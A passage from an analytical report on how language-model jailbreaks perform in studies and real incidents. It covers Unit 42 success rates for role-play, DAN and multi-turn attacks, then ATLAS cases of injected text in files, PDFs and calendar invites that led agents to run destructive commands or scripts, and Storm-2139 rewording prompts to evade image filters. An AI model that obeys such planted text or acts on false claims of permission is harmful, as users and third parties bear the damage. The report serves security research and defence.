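| Crescendo (multi-turn) | 52.5% |
| Average of all six single-turn strategies | 28.3% |

In Bad Likert Judge, the attacker asks the model to rate how harmful various replies are and then to write an example for each rating. Both multi-turn strategies did worse than a simple story. The single-turn average is low because it includes methods that hardly worked, one of which was designed to extract training data rather than produce malware. Crescendo may also have been at a disadvantage if the testers sent the same messages each time, because it works best when it adapts.

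Leaks were much rarer. Instruction override revealed a product's system instructions in 9.9% of attempts, while the other single-turn strategies and Crescendo never did. Asking a model to repeat one token thousands of times had once made popular models reproduce their training data, but only one product was still vulnerable to it.

The DAN persona had also become less effective. It succeeded 7.5% to 9.2% of the time, far less often than the strongest public persona did on GPT-4 in 2023. The prompts and targets differed, so the exact size of the drop means little, but Unit 42 reasonably attributes it to training against known attacks. Other role-play prompts still succeeded 48.5% to 69.9% of the time, so developers had apparently learned to block DAN much better than role-play in general.

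These figures are two years old, and they probably overstate how well simple storytelling attacks work on current models. DeepInception, which nests a request in layers of fiction, failed completely on GPT-5.1. Unit 42 also anonymised the products, so readers can't check which ones have improved.

### Prompts collected from public forums

DAN spread because people posted it online, and MITRE notes that users often publish working jailbreaks. Researchers have collected such prompts into test sets, including one called "DAN in the wild". These sets are useful for automated testing, but Unit 42 could not automate its tests through the products' web pages.

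A forum collection shows which prompts people shared, but not how often or why anyone used them, and many contributors may have been hobbyists. Developers can also read the forums and block popular prompts. The methods in the Talos logs are harder to block this way because a claim to own a server has no fixed wording, and honest users regularly make the same claim.

### Incidents in ATLAS

At least six of the case studies in ATLAS include a jailbreak. Five describe research exercises and one describes a real incident.

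| Target | Who attacked | What the jailbreak did |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding assistants | Researchers | Hidden text in a settings file presented a malicious addition to web pages as company policy |
| Claude's computer-use feature | Researchers | Text in a PDF described the computer as a safe test environment, and Claude ran a destructive command |
| OpenClaw, an AI agent | Researchers | A web page imitated the model's own reasoning, and the agent ran the researchers' script |
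| Applications that let AI agents run code | Researchers | Simple jailbreaks overcame refusals, and the researchers took control of the host system |
| Gemini | Researchers | Role-play and override text in a calendar invitation or email replaced normal replies with toxic content or promotions |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Storm-2139, a criminal group | Reworded requests got past filters and produced abusive images |

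In four of the five research exercises, the attacker planted text for someone else's AI system to read, whereas the attackers in the Talos logs asked their own assistants for help. The research cases show what could happen to users of AI agents, but they provide little evidence of how criminals get a model to help them.

Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, used them to enter Azure accounts, and sold access through its own software. Microsoft reported that when a filter blocked a prompt, the group tried again with changes such as descriptions in place of celebrities' names, altered wording, or technical notation. This is an adaptive attack with some obfuscation, unlike the plain claims of permission that Talos found. The group also faced a different obstacle, because a claim of permission won't get a prompt past a filter that looks for a celebrity's name.

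The ratio of five exercises to one incident is not evidence of how common real jailbreaks are, because criminals hide the kind of successes that researchers publish. Companies also choose which incidents to disclose, and may prefer those they have already stopped. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the weaknesses of built-in guardrails.

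Some real attacks in ATLAS needed no jailbreak. Malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 used an openly available coding model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, to generate commands for collecting files from victims' computers, and MITRE lists no jailbreak among the steps. In another case, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million queries and trained their own models on the answers. They did not need to get past refusals, because the violation was in who sent the prompts and for what purpose.

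### Whether laboratories study the right attacks

Most laboratory tests take an openly harmful request and measure whether disguising it gets the model to answer. The attackers in the Talos logs often asked for work that a security professional might legitimately request, and lied about having permission. A judge that reads only the reply can't score these attempts properly, because the same reply may be appropriate to give one user and harmful to give another.

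Testers could measure the problem by giving a model the same task with different evidence of permission. The user would supply a detailed authorisation in one version, only claim to have one in another, and make a claim that the files on the computer contradict in a third, as the mailing lists did in Talos' example. The testers would count the attackers who got help and the legitimate users who were refused. They would also need to split tasks across sessions, which single-conversation tests don't cover.

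Researchers who work on harder attacks can reply that simple methods prevail only where defences are weak, because an attacker has no reason to write a cipher if a false claim is enough. Two cases support this argument. The Storm-2139 group adapted its prompts when filters blocked them, and UK AISI's experts needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5. Models also differ greatly in robustness, and Talos does not separate its results by model version or date. Attackers who want biological weapons may be too rare to appear in such logs, yet one success could do more harm than thousands of mass-mailing campaigns.

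A provider can also block a subject regardless of the user's purpose, as Anthropic aims to do with penetration testing on its Fable models. False claims would then be useless and attackers would need a real jailbreak, but honest testers would also lose the model's help.

Attackers may respond to stronger defences by switching models rather than using more sophisticated jailbreaks. One Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. When it kept refusing, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent then copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.
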